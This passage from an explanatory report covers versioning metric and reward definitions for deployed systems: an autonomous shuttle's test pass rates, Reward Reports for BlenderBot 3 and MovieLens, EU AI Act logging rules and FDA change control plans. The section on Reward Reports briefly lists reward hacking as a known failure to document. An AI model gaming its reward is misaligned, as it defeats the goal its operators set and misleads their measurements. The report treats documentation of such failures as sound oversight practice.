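A new policy can also change which encounters fit the definition. Suppose an update makes the shuttle slow to walking pace near pedestrians, so that 200 of the 380 successful encounters now take place below 5 miles per hour and no longer fit the scenario. The 20 failures still fit, and the pass rate falls from 95% to 90% because the shuttle has become more careful. The operator should log the number of matching encounters next to the pass rate and investigate if that number changes sharply. When the operator widens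 a definition, it can report results for the old range and the added part separately.

Foretellix recommends running the same scenario definitions on data from before and after a software release. The tool stores each result with the version of the toolchain, the scenario description and its parameters, so that engineers can trace a difference to a change in the software or in the test. It also converts all recordings to a common format and filters out sensor noise with the same settings. The filter settings are part of the definition too, because a stronger filter could remove brief encounters.

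The toolchain version matters for another reason. The sample file that lists the scenarios loads most of their details from a library on the user's computer, apparently without specifying a version. Two engineers with the same file but different versions of the library could get different pass rates. (The documentation describes how customers might use the product and gives no results from a real project.)

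### Reward Reports

Version labels identify a definition but do not explain why someone changed it. For that purpose, Gilbert and colleagues propose a document called a Reward Report, which developers keep updating for as long as the system runs. It has six sections:

1. **System details:** who runs the system, and the dates on which the reward applies.
2. **Optimization intent:** the goal, the metrics inside the reward, the metrics the operator watches outside it, and known failures such as reward hacking.
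3. **Institutional interface:** which people and organisations the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
4. **Implementation:** how the developers chose and scaled the reward's terms, how they measure them, and whether the measurements have stayed consistent.
5. **Evaluation:** the tests before release, and how well they predict behaviour in service.
6. **System maintenance:** how often to revisit the document, which events should trigger an earlier update, and a change log.

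The change log is the main difference from a model card, which describes a model at one point in time. Each entry gives the date of an update, the reason for it and what the developers have learned since the previous update. A metric leaving its permitted range can trigger an update, so a monitor's alarm could lead to a new entry.

The main example is a Reward Report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. The researchers wrote the report with help from Meta's team, and it is most useful for the gaps it exposes. Meta had not published how often it would retrain the model, and its reasons for retraining were not entirely clear. The entry on measuring the reward's components is blank. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of the largest model's messages and flagged about 1% as off topic, so the feedback may mostly reflect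 exceptionally good or bad answers.

Meta had made no updates to its BlenderBot 3 chatbot by January 2023, so that example does not test the change log. A second example has six change log entries, but it describes an imaginary deployment of a traffic controller on a Californian motorway. In April 2021, officials notice that the controller slows diesel vehicles and begin to track those vehicles separately. In June, residents of a nearby city complain about diesel traffic on their streets, and the officials use the earlier entries to find the cause.

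MovieLens provides a real history, though the researchers compiled it from a published account of the site. Until November 2014, MovieLens ranked films by the rating it predicted a user would give. It then switched to

0.9 × (rank by predicted rating) + 0.1 × (rank by recent popularity)

where each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. Take an obscure film with ranks of 0.95 and 0.20, and a popular one with ranks of 0.90 and 0.90. The obscure film came first under the old definition, but under the new one it scores 0.875 and the popular film scores 0.90. Someone who compared the average predicted rating of the top ten films before and after that date might wrongly conclude that the prediction model had deteriorated.

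The MovieLens change log does not mention this new formula, although its November 2014 entry covers the new interface, the choice of prediction models and several other changes. Only the section on optimization intent describes the change in reward.

There is little sign that companies have adopted Reward Reports. The project's website, Reward Reports, presents the idea as a proposal with many open questions and names no company that uses it. The researchers organised a workshop at an academic conference to produce more examples. Lambert, in *Deep RL Course documentation*, explains that volunteers write the reports in public because many influential systems belong to private companies with little regulation, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public". Outsiders can describe a published reward but cannot record unpublished changes to its weights.

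Other researchers have taken up parts of the idea. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists Reward Reports among ways to document AI systems. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes an "evidence card" on which researchers would list every component of the reward with its scale and timing, all constraints, and who took part in choosing them. It also recommends testing how changes in the reward affect a policy's results.

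Gilbert, who co-invented Reward Reports, has since written with Mehta and Rogers that the format falls short of tracking a system's performance on key metrics over time (*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, 2023). They suggest sorting user feedback into standard measures, such as accuracy and toxicity, and using the results to update each report. Those measures would also need versions for the results to be comparable over time.

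### Legal duties to record changes

The EU's AI Act imposes record-keeping duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include some systems for hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to:

- situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
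- the provider's monitoring of the system after it reaches the market
- monitoring by the organisation that uses the system

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for an operator who wants to rescore last winter's data and compare it with this winter's.

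These duties do not apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains an amending regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new starting dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. (The Act leaves road vehicles mainly to separate approval rules, so it would not directly impose these duties on the shuttle.)

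Article 12 does not mention reward weights, metric code or alarm thresholds. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each prediction, giving every dataset a unique identifier and labelling each training run so that engineers can reconstruct how a model was made. The guide counts drift detection as monitoring after release. A provider who follows this advice should also record the definition behind each drift score. Otherwise, engineers cannot tell from the log whether the system changed or the definition of the score did.

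*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs with inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient when people and AI systems work together. Many failures arise from unclear roles or poor oversight, which such logs do not capture.

Article 72, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to follow a written plan after release to collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Annex IV requires technical documentation to explain what the system is designed to optimize and describe relevant changes over its lifetime. This requirement comes closest to a duty to record changes in the reward. The Commission later proposed to stop prescribing a harmonised monitoring plan, according to a summary on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments share documents.

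The starting dates may also differ between duties. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the monitoring and incident reporting rules as applying to some Annex I products since 2 August 2026. If that is correct, manufacturers of those products have to monitor them two years before the logging rules apply.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for much of the record in advance. A manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes it intends to make after approval. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The agency's guidance, which it finalised for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, recommends three parts:

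- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will manage data, retrain the model, test the result against acceptance criteria and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The guidance is not binding and does not prescribe version labels for rewards, but acceptance criteria depend on the metric's definition staying the same. For example, a plan might require an updated model to detect 90% of tumours. If the manufacturer later excluded tumours smaller than 5 millimetres from the count, a result of 91% would no longer show that the model met the criterion the FDA agreed to.

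### How strict versioning should be

Most numerical metrics take little storage. A ten-minute shuttle trip with ten deceleration readings a second produces 6,000 readings, or about 24 kilobytes at four bytes each. At 50 trips a day, a year of readings takes up less than half a gigabyte. Keeping them lets the operator apply any future definition of a hard brake to past trips. Camera recordings are much larger, so the operator might keep them only for near misses and a random sample of other trips.

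If every edit to the code creates a new version and starts a new series, no series will be long enough to provide a baseline. To avoid this, the operator can run the old and new code on a fixed set of logged trips. If all the scores match, the series can continue under the new label. The set should include rare events such as contacts, because an error in the code that handles them would not affect the scores of ordinary trips.

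The larger burden is staff time. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI systems and 22 empirical studies of their use. They found that practical difficulties often keep organisations from getting the expected benefits, and that organisations need to consider how much detail to require and how much of the work to automate.

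Records kept by hand are also prone to error. The gap in the MovieLens log is one example. Another is the imaginary traffic report, where one section dates the first record of the diesel problem to version 0.3 and the change log dates it to version 0.4. Software should therefore attach the version labels, and people should write only what software cannot supply, such as the reason for a change and its expected effect.

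Versioning is most useful for metrics that can trigger a disruptive response. Without a record of the new penalty, the shuttle's operator might react to a fall in the score from 8.0 to 7.5 by rolling back a policy that brakes hard 20% less often. Strict versioning is justified for metrics that can cause a rollback or that support a safety claim, but not for a chart that an engineer uses for a single afternoon.

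Strict rules may also discourage developers from correcting a bad definition, since each correction requires rescoring and new thresholds. A complete version history does not fix an outdated reward, so the operator should still make the correction and report results under both definitions for an overlapping period. The operator should also decide before the release which definition will count. Otherwise, staff could choose whichever one makes the update look better.
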